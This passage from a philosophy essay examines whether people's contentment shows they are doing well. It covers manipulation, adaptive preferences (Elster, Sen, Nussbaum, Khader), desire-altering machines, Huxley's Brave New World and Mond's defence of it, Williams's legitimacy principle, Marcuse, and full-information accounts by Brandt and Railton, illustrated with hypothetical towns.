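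Dworkin's later view suggests looking at what an influence leaves people able to do. Good education usually equips pupils to question it, even when it began with habit and praise, whereas the girl's school punished questions, though the difference is one of degree. In Town D, we could find out whether residents heard from anyone who disagreed with the persuader, whether they knew who was paying him, and whether those who later changed their minds could say so without losing their friends. Beth remains a counterexample, since the brainwashers might leave her able to question her values but ensure that she always reaches the same answer. But ordinary persuaders have much less control over their audiences than the dean's team had over Beth, so we could learn a good deal about a real town from evidence about open debate and second thoughts.

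### When nobody has manipulated anyone

Even a perfect test for manipulation would not catch every judgement that seems a poor guide to a person's good. Hawkins makes this point with Quoyle, the hero of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News* (1993), who adores a wife who steals from him and openly sleeps with other men. In the novel, his family mistreats him as a child. Hawkins removes the mistreatment and instead imagines him born unusually sensitive to rejection, in a family that happens to admire good looks and confidence. He is awkward and shy, adopts his parents' standards, fails to meet them, and comes to think he deserves very little.

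Quoyle's low opinion of himself grew out of his own temperament and an ordinary upbringing, so it is hard to call inauthentic. More information may not change it, because people can learn that they are talented and lovable and still feel worthless. He may therefore satisfy both of Sumner's conditions and still rate his marriage far more favourably than he would if he thought better of himself.

The obvious repair is to add a third condition, that a person must have a reasonable level of self-esteem, but Hawkins doubts that Sumner could accept it. We decide that someone's self-esteem is too low largely by judging that his choices are bad for him, so we would need a view about what is good for Quoyle before we could apply the condition. A subjectivist could refuse to add it and say that the marriage is as good for Quoyle as he sincerely takes it to be. Hawkins thinks we can reject that answer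 without claiming that some things are good for people who could never appreciate them. Quoyle would appreciate a kinder life if he were living it, but he cannot yet see it as better for someone like him.

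## Changing what people want instead of what they have

Quoyle expects little because of his temperament, but people more often lower their expectations to fit their options. Preferences formed or lowered this way are called adaptive preferences. Persuasion had the same effect in Town D.

### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox sees some grapes out of reach, tells himself they are sour, and stops wanting them. In the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster used this fable to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone barred the fox from eating the grapes, such a utilitarian would conclude that the fox had lost nothing. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he already believed he could not have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

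The fox acquires a false belief about the grapes and loses a desire for them. Sumner's information condition deals with the false belief. But the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes while knowing that they were ripe, and then there would be no mistake to correct. The people of Town D may likewise have stopped wanting things without being mistaken about them.

Elster contrasted the fox with people who engage in character planning. These people see the limits on their options and deliberately train themselves to want things within those limits, as Stoics and Buddhists have recommended. He thought character planning was compatible with autonomy, whereas the fox's adaptation happens "behind the back" of the person concerned. He also noticed that people like the fox tend to belittle what they cannot have and to give up more than they need to. Character planners are more likely to learn to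 value what they can have, and they can fit their wants exactly to their options.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster's distinction but finds his explanations of it unsatisfactory. Adaptation cannot be bad just because it is unconscious, since we seldom decide to become hungry or sleepy. Nor does a change in desires become autonomous just because it is guided by a person's desires about her own desires. Marilyn Friedman described a woman brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, she acts on that wish, yet she hardly seems more autonomous.

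Colburn argues that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could not easily keep believing the grapes were sour if he realized he believed it only because they were out of reach. By contrast, a runner with bad knees who takes up swimming can know why she switched and still love swimming. We could apply this test in Town D by telling residents why they stopped wanting better jobs and seeing whether they still did not want them. But the test is about autonomy, and people can knowingly give up something very good.

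### Contentment and deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptation to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing. Sen observed that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and keep their hopes modest, so their satisfaction understates how much they lack. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Almost none of the widows did, although they were an especially deprived group.

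Nussbaum described malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust, after which they became much more discontented. If satisfaction were all that mattered, the programme would have harmed them.

Sen and Nussbaum therefore preferred to look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, read and move about freely. Under Sen's simplest rule for comparing standards of living, one way of life ranks higher than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of any other valuable thing. If Town A has better work and closer friendships than Town D, and is no worse in other respects, it ranks higher however content Town D's residents are. But the rule cannot rank two towns if one has closer friendships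 and the other has better work, because it does not weigh these things against each other.

### When adaptation is wise

Elster began his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question "Did he not do better than to complain?" A photographer who goes blind at 40 could spend the next 30 years longing to take pictures, or she could come to care more about music. If her sight will not return, it is hard to see what she would gain from the longing. Almost everyone has to make similar changes as they age.

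Critics of Sen and Nussbaum also warn against dismissing what poor or oppressed people say. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that people who go along with a bad arrangement may not have lowered their standards. A woman who lets her husband control the money may want both an income of her own and a marriage but, unable to have both, choose the option she thinks is better. Some of the Bengali widows may have known they were ill but seen no point in saying so. Their answers would still mislead a researcher, but the remedy would be to make honesty safe and useful for them rather than to overrule what they said.

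Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, objects to dismissing disabled people's reports that their lives are good. If we call these reports adaptive because we already believe that disability makes life worse, we are assuming an answer to the question their testimony could help us settle. Everyone's preferences fit their circumstances to some extent. Few people, for example, resent being unable to fly. So a match between what people want and what they can get is not enough evidence to dismiss their reports. It would help to know, for instance, whether they keep the preference when new options open up.

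Even in clear cases of oppression, adapting can make a person better or worse off. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, discusses a theory on which only enjoyment is good for people, but enjoying something worthwhile is better for them. Suppose enjoying one's own oppression counts a fifth as much as enjoying something worthwhile. One woman has 10 units of enjoyment from worthwhile things, then comes to like her restrictions and gets 3 of her 10 units from them. Her well-being falls from 10 to 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.6. Another has no enjoyment until she comes to like her restrictions, which gives her 3 units. Her well-being rises from 0 to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The exact discount is invented, but Fanciullo reaches the same two verdicts.

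Someone might object that the theory implies we should give the second woman a joke book instead of an education if both would cheer her up equally. Fanciullo replies that what would benefit her most and what she deserves are separate questions. He adds that education and health usually allow people to enjoy far more in the long run, and that it is hard to appreciate what you have when you are hungry or in pain.

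### A machine and a pill

*The Desire Machine* (Forrester 2024) describes an extreme case of adaptation, in which minor brain surgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You return to the real world and nothing frustrates you, but you also lose any motivation to act and become lethargic. This machine changes your desires to match the real world, whereas the experience machine supplies a false world that matches your desires. Every desire is fulfilled afterwards, which isn't true on the experience machine, so Forrester argues that desire theories as well as hedonism wrongly imply that you should have the surgery.

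The lethargy makes our reaction harder to interpret, because we may recoil partly because we expect such a person to neglect her health and end up in pain. The philosopher Richard Arneson gives an example that avoids this difficulty. He imagines that he is married, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and taking it would make him more satisfied over his lifetime. He would have no false beliefs and plenty to do. We can also suppose that everyone who loves him takes a similar pill, so nobody misses him.

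Many people would still refuse. John Rawls objected that theories that recommend such changes treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment for the sake of more satisfaction. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* raises the related question of whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to acquire a desire to plug in. If he could easily acquire one, he could become like Victor.

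Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests if she took them. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Her desires would be equally satisfied either way, but Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. If he is right, the desires she already has matter in a way that equally satisfied replacements would not.

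### Whose desires set the standard

Arneson's earlier and later selves would disagree about the pill. Asking him afterwards wouldn't settle which self is right, any more than asking Beth after her brainwashing would settle her case. He would have no wish to go back while he was on the pill, but if a second pill restored his old desires, he might well call the first one a mistake.

Forrester finds problems with both standpoints. If we judge a change by the desires a person had before it, nearly every change looks bad, because people who stop wanting something also stop working for it. By that standard, we should never have given up our childhood ambitions. If we judge by the desires the person has afterwards, desires that are easier to satisfy look better. Someone who could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking should then choose woodworking, which seems sensible.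 But the easiest desires to satisfy are those that events already fulfil, so the same reasoning favours the desire machine.

The choice of standpoint can reverse the ranking in Town D. The table again scores the resident with ten desires, four of them fulfilled, giving 1 for each fulfilled desire and −1 for each unfulfilled one.

| What happens | Judged by the desires he then has | Judged by his original ten |
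|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 − 6 = −2 | −2 |
| His circumstances improve | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 |
| Persuasion removes six desires | 4 − 0 = 4 | −2 |
| Persuasion also adds five easy desires | 9 − 0 = 9 | −2 |

If the persuader removes the six unfulfilled desires and adds five that are certain to be fulfilled, the resident scores 9, more than he would if his circumstances improved. The final column is based on the view that satisfying people's existing preferences is good, but creating new preferences in order to satisfy them adds nothing. On this view, persuasion does him no good.

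But the same view would treat the blind photographer as worse off for the rest of her life because of her old ambition. It would also give no weight to a new parent's love for a child. We could fix the first problem by counting an abandoned desire as a loss only if it could otherwise have been fulfilled. The photographer then loses nothing by adapting, while Faith loses her chance to go into space. The resident of Town D loses five desires that better circumstances would have fulfilled. This seems about right, but someone has to judge what was possible, and that should not be an employer who benefits from modest ambitions.

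Another approach requires new desires to grow coherently out of old ones. This rules out desires created by sudden surgery, but Forrester notes that an adult's desires are rarely a coherent extension of what she wanted at five. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires is perfectly coherent. Even if coherence gave you a reason to avoid the machine, a desire theory would still imply that people who had been through it were doing better than everyone else.

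Forrester therefore proposes that a desire is fitting when its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. The more fitting a desire is, the more its fulfilment adds to well-being. After the surgery you would want every injustice that occurs, but on this view fulfilling those desires would do you little or no good. What is desirable can vary between individuals, though it does not depend wholly on what anyone wants. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, for example, but not for its owner. Many desire theorists will think this gives up too much of their theory. The proposal also helps less with Town D, because wanting a quiet job and a few acquaintances is not obviously unfitting.

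How long someone has held a desire may matter too. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories misjudge the importance of fleeting and long-standing desires. A wish a resident acquired from a speech last week does not seem to matter as much as an ambition he had held for decades, even if he feels the new wish just as strongly.

Rosa Terlazzo argues in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* that we don't have to choose one standpoint. On her view, even a worrying adaptive preference can be good for the person who ends up with it, though bad from the standpoint of the person she was before. For example, a girl whose parents take her out of school and raise her for domestic life might love that life by the time she is 40. A career she doesn't want might then do her less good than the life she has. But at 12, she would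 have been better off staying in school and developing other desires. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely accepted theories of well-being.

On her view, we can respect the woman's attachment to her home and still campaign to keep girls in school. Likewise, being open to the persuader could have been bad for the people of Town D, but it could also be unkind to make them ambitious again now unless they could get what they would then want.

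### A planner who can shape desires

Parents and teachers shape what children want before the children have settled desires, so they often cannot simply defer to what the children already want. Arneson compared how three theories of well-being would guide a planner with this power. A hedonist planner would instil whatever desires lead to the most pleasure. A desire-theory planner would instil strong desires that are easy to fulfil, much as the rulers do in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. An objective-list planner would encourage people to want things that are worth having and within their reach.

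The hedonist planner would approve of the persuasion in Town D if it made life there more pleasant than any alternative. The desire theorist might approve too, and would add as many easily satisfied desires as possible. Counting only desires that survive full information would not stop this planner, who could instil desires that pass the test. The objective-list planner would want to know what the residents gave up. If they stopped wanting bigger houses than their neighbours', they may have lost nothing of value and gained time for their friends, but if they stopped wanting close friends, they are missing something good, and their contentment makes them less likely to look for it.

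Arneson favours the objective-list approach, which leads to the most plausible conclusion about Town D. It is also the hardest for the planner to apply, because the planner has to know what is worth wanting. A planner with a mistaken list could raise people to want the wrong things, and they would have few desires left that might lead them to complain.

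## Huxley's Brave New World and the contented society

The most detailed picture of such a planner is fictional. *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) imagines a World State that shapes its citizens' desires from before birth and then supplies nearly everything they want. The novel works out what it might take to keep a whole society content, though it is not evidence of what conditioning would do to real people. In it, one of the State's rulers seriously defends the result.

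### How the World State keeps people content

The World State grows its citizens in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas, who do the most demanding work, down to Epsilons. Hatchery workers split each egg meant for the three lowest castes into as many as 96 identical embryos. Because Epsilon work does not require human intelligence, they also give lower-caste embryos less oxygen, which stunts the brain first. Future tropical workers get hard X-rays whenever their bottles pass through a cool tunnel, so they come to dread the cold. The hatchery's director explains that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

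Conditioning continues in the nursery. Nurses put eight-month-old Deltas on the floor near roses and picture books, wait until the babies are playing happily, and then sound a siren and electrify the floor. After 200 such lessons the children will hate books and flowers for life. Older children hear recorded slogans in their sleep. Sleep-teaching had failed to teach facts, since a boy could recite a sentence about the Nile but could not use it to name the longest river in Africa. It works for attitudes because children don't have to understand them. A recording tells Beta children how glad they are to be Betas. They hear it 120 times a night, three nights a week, for 30 months, or about 47,000 times in total.

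The state has also removed most of what might make people feel strongly. There are no parents or marriages, and when a woman called Lenina sees only one man for four months, her friend scolds her. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, keeps old books locked away and limits science to immediate practical problems. If anything still goes wrong, people can take the drug soma for "a holiday from the facts".

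Earlier governments had tried force. They machine-gunned 800 people who refused to consume enough and gassed 2,000 lovers of culture at the British Museum, before deciding that conditioning was slower but surer. But the system does not satisfy everyone. Bernard Marx, an undersized Alpha, is lonely and resentful, and his friend Helmholtz Watson wants to write something better than propaganda. The state sends people like them to remote islands.

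### Mond's argument with the Savage

John, whom the others call the Savage, grew up on a reservation with the works of Shakespeare. Near the end of the novel he asks Mond what the citizens have given up for their happiness. Mond's defence amounts to this argument:

1. People are well off when they are safe and healthy, get what they want, and never want what they cannot get.
2. Everyone can live like this only if society is stable.
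3. Great art, free science, religion and passionate attachment threaten stability.
4. It is more important for everyone to be well off than to have any of these things.
5. So the state is right to sacrifice them.

Mond acknowledges that the sacrifice matters. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel as well as see, and he sometimes regrets giving up his career in physics.

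John's case is more scattered, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

1. Some things, such as poetry, courage and goodness, have a worth that does not depend on whether anyone prizes them.
2. People can have these things only if they face real danger, effort and loss.
3. The World State has abolished danger, effort and loss.
4. So its citizens lack much of what is most worth having, however content they are.

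Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to hunger, typhoid and torture. John claims them all.

Mond supports his view of stability with two experiments. The Controllers once settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. The Controllers also gave the whole of Ireland a four-hour working day, which led only to unrest and a sharp rise in soma use. But the state had already conditioned the people in both experiments. The Alphas had learned to expect Alpha work, and most of the Irish workers had presumably learned to hate solitude and books, so it is no surprise that they had little use for free time. Neither result is evidence of how people with a different upbringing would have managed.

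John's second premise is too strong for the conclusion he draws. Courage may require danger, but it does not require typhoid, and a society could vaccinate people and still let them watch *Othello*. In a later foreword, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that John could choose only between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive life in a village. The islands suggest a third possibility, since Mond says that the most interesting people in the world live there and never suggests that their communities fall apart.

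Two of Mond's other replies are less successful. When John asks whether there is something in living dangerously, Mond says that doctors already flood everyone's body with adrenalin once a month to provide every benefit of fear and rage. John wants real danger, so they are disagreeing about what would be missing from the experience machine that Nozick described four decades later. Mond also argues that calling the citizens degraded means applying a foreign standard, like judging one game by the rules of another. If that were right, nobody could criticise any society from outside. Mond himself ignores this principle when he admits that *Othello* is better than the feelies.

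### Huxley's view in 1958

In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) wrote that his predictions were coming true much sooner than he had expected. He believed that rulers control people more effectively by rewarding them than by frightening them, so he expected the future to look more like his novel than like George Orwell's *1984*.

Huxley described soma as a political institution because the daily ration protected the state against unrest and subversive ideas. He doubted that anyone would ever make such a drug, but thought that new tranquillisers, LSD and early antidepressants each had some of its effects and did little physical harm. A dictator would not have to force anyone to take them. Making the pills available would probably be enough, since American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions a year for tranquillisers. Huxley objected partly because he thought that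 people sometimes ought to be tense, and that a calm population might not resist its rulers enough.

His evidence about persuasion was weaker. He cited a 1955 review of ten studies, which found no clear proof that people learn while asleep. Yet he concluded that suggestions made during light sleep work about as well as hypnosis, relying partly on hypnotists' reports and testimonials from people who had bought recordings to play under their pillows. A better study of 162 patients in pain after surgery found that 14 per cent got relief from every injection of plain water, while about 30 per cent never did. Huxley inferred that a skilled propagandist could always find a receptive minority, but the same figures suggest that no single method would work on everybody.

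Huxley argued that liberty is valuable because people are born so different from one another that a uniform life cannot suit them all. If conditioning could remove those differences, he wrote, there would be no need for liberty. The World State has nearly done this with its Deltas by mass-producing twins and training them identically. His argument therefore explains why real people would suffer in such a society, but gives no reason to think that a Delta does.

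### Are the citizens doing well?

According to Mond, a lower-caste worker does seven and a half hours of easy work a day and spends the rest of his time on soma, games, sex and the feelies. A hedonist who believes Mond must say that the worker's life is going well. A desire theorist has trouble disagreeing, because the worker gets nearly everything he wants. An objective-list theorist can object that the worker lacks knowledge, love and achievement.

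Sumner's theory seems to discount the worker's satisfaction, since the state gave him the standards by which he judges his life. But Sumner exempted infants from his conditions, and an Epsilon whose brain never developed normally may be no more able than an infant to form his own values. If so, his enjoyment would count in full, and the more the state damaged an embryo, the less reason we would have to discount the adult's contentment. To avoid this result, a defender of Sumner could say that the damage itself was the harm, because it took away the capacity for a kind of life that might have gone better.

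The Deltas are a slightly different case, because we know something about what they liked before the conditioning. As babies they crawled eagerly towards the roses and books. They had much less of a point of view than Terlazzo's 12-year-old girl, who could have said that she wanted to stay at school, but the state did suppress an interest they already had.

A hedonist can criticise the World State too. It once conditioned the lower castes to love the countryside, but stopped because flowers are free and keep no factories busy. It now makes them hate nature but love country sports that require elaborate equipment. A government trying to maximise pleasure would have little reason to abolish a free one. A hedonist could still maintain that the Deltas have better lives than most people in history. The strongest objection to that claim comes from the treatment of the embryos. Suppose a nurse deprived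 a healthy newborn of oxygen, and he grew up cheerful but unable to read. Most of us would think she had harmed him, even if he enjoyed his life more than he otherwise would have. A hedonist has to deny this, perhaps by arguing that we are thinking of the trouble such a child would have in our world and forgetting that the World State has arranged everything to suit him.

The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks the novel treats engineered happiness unfairly. He makes his case in an essay from 2000, reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017). In the section *False Happiness*, he argues that one fictional drug gives us no grounds for condemning every society that uses drugs. He expects our descendants to have new ideas, new kinds of introspection and even new senses, and to be nothing like people who are drunk or stoned.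 He also points out that the World State never got rid of unpleasant feelings, which is partly why its citizens need soma. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he also argues that since some people are depressed all their lives, there is no reason why lifelong happiness should be impossible. He imagines people with the energy and optimism of mania who remain stable and sane.

Pearce is right that we can learn little about a better drug from the shallowness of soma. But much of his future's appeal comes from the ideas, insight and energy that accompany the happiness, and many objective lists would include these. To find out whether the happiness is enough, we would have to imagine a drug that gives as much pleasure without them. That drug would be a stronger soma, and people who disliked the original would probably dislike it too.

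In *Things Go Wrong*, another section of the essay, Pearce dismisses harms that nobody ever suffers as fantasies and treats a happy dystopia as close to a contradiction. He states the mental-state view clearly here but does not argue for it. Anyone who thinks Parfit's exiled parent is worse off for a failure he never hears about already believes in harms that people do not feel.

In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, McCormick replies to Pearce that only people who can afford such technologies will benefit from them. A government could answer this objection to unequal access by paying for everyone. The World State does this with soma, and in return it gets a population that never causes trouble.

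### From contented citizens to a flourishing society

If a society flourishes to the extent that its members' lives go well, a hedonist who thinks that nearly all the citizens are doing well has to conclude that the World State is flourishing. On other theories of well-being, the citizens' lives may be going less well. But some objections to the World State concern how it is organised, and these would apply even if each citizen were doing fairly well at present.

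Mond says that the ideal population is like an iceberg, with eight-ninths of it below the water line, and that the people below are happier than those above. Suppose the lower castes rate their lives at 9 and the upper castes at 7. The average is (8 × 9 + 1 × 7) / 9, or about 8.8, and anyone using these ratings to measure inequality would conclude that the Alphas were the deprived group. They would miss that the state stunted the Epsilons so that nobody else would have to do their work. One can think this unjust however pleasant an Epsilon's life is.

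A person who gives up an ambition in an ordinary society still lives among people who have kept theirs, and their example may change her mind. In *Brave New World*, no Delta has a neighbour who reads for pleasure. When everyone in a caste has the same narrow wants, its members lose the usual way of discovering that they might have wanted something else.

The Controllers get some feedback on their policies, but they also suppress it. Mond judged the four-hour day a failure because unrest and soma use went up. But when John throws away a group of Deltas' soma ration and they riot, the police spray soma vapour and play a recorded speech, and within two minutes the rioters are hugging each other. If a policy made people worse off without provoking a riot, the harm might never come to light, since nobody can do independent research on it. This should worry hedonists too, because the citizens may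 be having much less pleasure than they could, and nobody would be able to tell.

The lower castes in *Brave New World* presumably approved of country walks when the state had taught them to love nature, and they approve of country sports now. Their approval could not show which policy was better for them, because under both they got what they had been taught to want. The rulers chose between the policies by looking at factory output. A government that decides what people will want can win their approval for many different policies, including ones that mainly serve the government.

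### Can approval justify the power that produced it?

The philosopher Bernard Williams treated this problem as one of political legitimacy. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) distinguishes legitimate rule from domination. On his view, rulers owe their subjects a justification, and merely having power over them does not provide one. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) explains that a lack of complaints does not establish legitimacy either, because Williams thought that coercive power can drill people into accepting it. He therefore added the "critical theory principle", which Aytac's *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022) describes as the idea that people's acceptance of a justification for power should not be the product of that same power.

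By this principle, a Beta's gladness about the caste system does nothing to justify it, because the state produced that gladness through its own loudspeakers. The principle does not show that the Beta is badly off. It also does not show that the system has no justification, since Mond's argument from stability does not rely on anyone's approval. But Mond owes that argument to the people who live under the system, and he has helped to make most of them incapable of assessing it. He laughs at the idea that a Delta could know what liberty is.

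The principle is hard to apply. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, presents Williams's test as whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. We can ask this about an adult in Town D, who had a life before the persuader arrived. The question is much less clear for a Delta, because no unconditioned version of him has ever existed. Ordinary governments create a different difficulty because they run schools, which usually teach children to think well of their country. So Williams's principle, like Sumner's autonomy condition, needs a way to distinguish education from manipulation.

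Herbert Marcuse (1964) directed a broader accusation at rich democracies. In *One-Dimensional Man*, he described life in advanced industrial societies as a comfortable "unfreedom" and argued that much of what people there want is false needs. He defined these as needs that particular social interests impose on people in order to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice (quoted in Hall of People's *Herbert Marcuse*). Satisfying a false need may feel very good, but Marcuse called the result "euphoria in unhappiness". The Deltas' passion for equipment-heavy sports fits the definition well, because the state instilled it to keep them working and buying. Marcuse also counted as false needs most of the ordinary desires to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend.

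Both thinkers face the charge of paternalism, of setting aside what people say about their own lives because they think they know better. The charge is more damaging to Marcuse because he has to decide which of other people's needs are false, and he counts much of what they enjoy among them. He said that individuals must ultimately decide this for themselves, but only once they are free to give their own answer. Until then, the critic decides both what they really need and whether they are free.

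Williams's principle is more modest. It bars rulers from citing approval that they have manufactured, but it doesn't specify what people ought to want. Someone still has to judge where the approval came from, and Huxley's later essays show how this can go wrong. He wrote that victims of mind-manipulation believe themselves free, and that only other people can see that they are not. If we would expect a victim to sincerely deny being manipulated, then no denial can count against the accusation. To avoid this problem, we can require evidence about how people came to approve. The novel contains plenty, including a nursery that uses an electrified floor to condition infants. A critic who shows only that people are content with things he dislikes has not shown that anyone manipulated them.

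Even good evidence of manipulation does not give a critic the right to take over. John tells the Deltas that he will make them free whether they want it or not, and throws their soma out of the window. He may be right that their contentment does not justify the system, but he takes away something they have learned to depend on and offers nothing they can use. Terlazzo's view suggests a better reform, which would let adults keep their soma but stop giving babies electric shocks. The reformers would still be shaping the next generation just as surely as Mond does, as he could object, but children who grow up with books and without the shocks would be better able to judge what the reformers had done.

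## What a fully informed person would want

People can approve of their lives because they know too little about the alternatives, even if nobody has conditioned them. Many philosophers have therefore proposed replacing actual approval with informed approval, meaning what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned without error. This differs from Sumner's information condition, under which we check whether a person would still be satisfied if she knew the truth. Theories of informed approval are versions of desire theory, so a person can benefit from getting what she would want if informed, even if she never feels satisfied with it.

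### From a perfect forecast to an ideal advisor

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick's solution, which explains a person's good by what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The forecast has to be emotional because the woman could know the facts about the marriage without knowing how it would feel to live in it.

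In 1979, Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it involves no therapist. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts as vividly as possible, and we see which of her desires survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that these facts come from the science of the day and publicly accessible evidence. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt ruled out prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings because he wanted only facts and logic to act on the person's desires. A desire that would fade under this treatment is irrational, and every other desire is rational. Suppose a woman has hated dogs since one knocked her over when she was four. Her hatred is irrational if it would fade once she had often pictured how friendly most dogs are, and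 rational otherwise. Brandt proposed that we ask what it is rational to desire instead of what is good.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described an ideal advisor, an imagined and fully informed version of the person. For an actual man, A, the advisor is A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. Railton asked what A+ would want A to want, or at least to seek, if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. He did not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For instance, A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for. Murphy (1999) notes that Sidgwick and Brandt did not ask Railton's second-order question.

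Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country and craves milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated, though he cannot tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows that clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking everything into account, he would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

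In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles, and wakes up feeling much better. After more trips like this, he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without learning why they help. Railton thinks experience often brings our wants closer to our interests, because bad choices tend to feel bad. If he is right, satisfaction is reasonable evidence of well-being in ordinary conditions. But a drug that kept Lonnie cheerful while he was dehydrated would have hidden the milk's effect, and he might have gone on drinking it.

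### The two tests in Towns B, C and D

Railton's test works best in Town C. A resident's fully informed advisor knows that her neighbours dislike her. If she wants real friends, he would want her to look for them elsewhere, so her contentment with her neighbours is weak evidence of what is good for her. But if there is nobody better to befriend, he might prefer that she never learn the truth.

Brandt's test is less suited to Town C because it uses only facts that public evidence supports. If the neighbours hide their feelings perfectly, there is no such evidence, and the resident's desire to spend her evenings with them could pass the test.

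Brandt's ban on artificially induced feelings suggests that residents of Town B should take the test while off the drug. The test might remove a desire that depended on the false belief that the drug was harmless, but it would not remove a craving that facts do not affect. Sennett points out that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends has a rational desire by Brandt's definition. Railton's advisor can do better, because he can understand a craving and still wish the resident did not have it. If the drug causes no craving, the advisor's answer depends on what else the resident cares about. But we also have to stipulate that the advisor is not on the drug himself.

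Suppose 40 of Town D's 100 residents gave up their ambitions because the persuader told them, falsely, that ambitious people are nearly all miserable. The other 60 gave theirs up because months of speeches changed what they care about. On either test, learning the facts may well restore the ambitions of the 40, but it could easily leave the other 60 unchanged.

### Knowing what every life would be like

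An advisor has to know what each life open to a person would be like in order to rank them all. Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), describes the hope of reaching a "birds-eye point of view" over one's options. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could occupy that point of view.

*Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the debate, breaks Sobel's argument into cases. An advisor who has not lived a life may lack knowledge that only experience could give him. If he lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how he experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an advisor who has had many kisses cannot find out what a kiss would be like for someone who had never had one. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he may reach conflicting judgements from inside the different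 lives. To compare them, he would have to hold all the points of view at once, and some are incompatible.

Rosati made a similar objection, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes who you are, because you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

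Several replies lower the standard the advisor must meet. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that an advisor could assess a life from knowledge about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it, and that Sobel asks for more than we expect of even our most reliable everyday judgements. Railton had already allowed that an advisor might find several lives equally good. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that her arguments do not affect theories that limit the advisor to what the person can know.

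These replies seem adequate for most practical questions. Lonnie-Plus needs to know about dehydration, not about every life Lonnie might lead, and the woman in Town C is missing one important fact. Town D is a harder case because a resident who no longer cares about achievement may be unable to feel what success would have meant to him before the speeches, which is what he most needs to know to compare the two lives.

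Loeb (1995) largely agreed with Sobel and added practical doubts. It could take lifetimes to learn enough, and each new fact might reverse the conclusion. Brandt avoided some of these problems by using only the science of the day, but Loeb objected that a person's good would then vary with the state of science. Before anyone understood dehydration, Lonnie's desire for milk could have passed Brandt's test, though the milk would have done him just as much harm.

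Railton's advisor knows every fact, so scientific ignorance doesn't affect his answer. But the facts may not lead him to one definite answer. Railton argued that we can often predict how a single new belief would change someone's desires, and that a long series of such steps might take us from the actual person (A) to the fully informed advisor (A+). He acknowledged that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'".

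### Why listen to the advisor?

Rosati also questioned whether we have any reason to care what the advisor wants. A woman might have no empathy and freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to feel empathy to understand how this hurts them, and may then want her to be kinder. But she may not care what an empathetic person wants, in the same way that someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover would like it.

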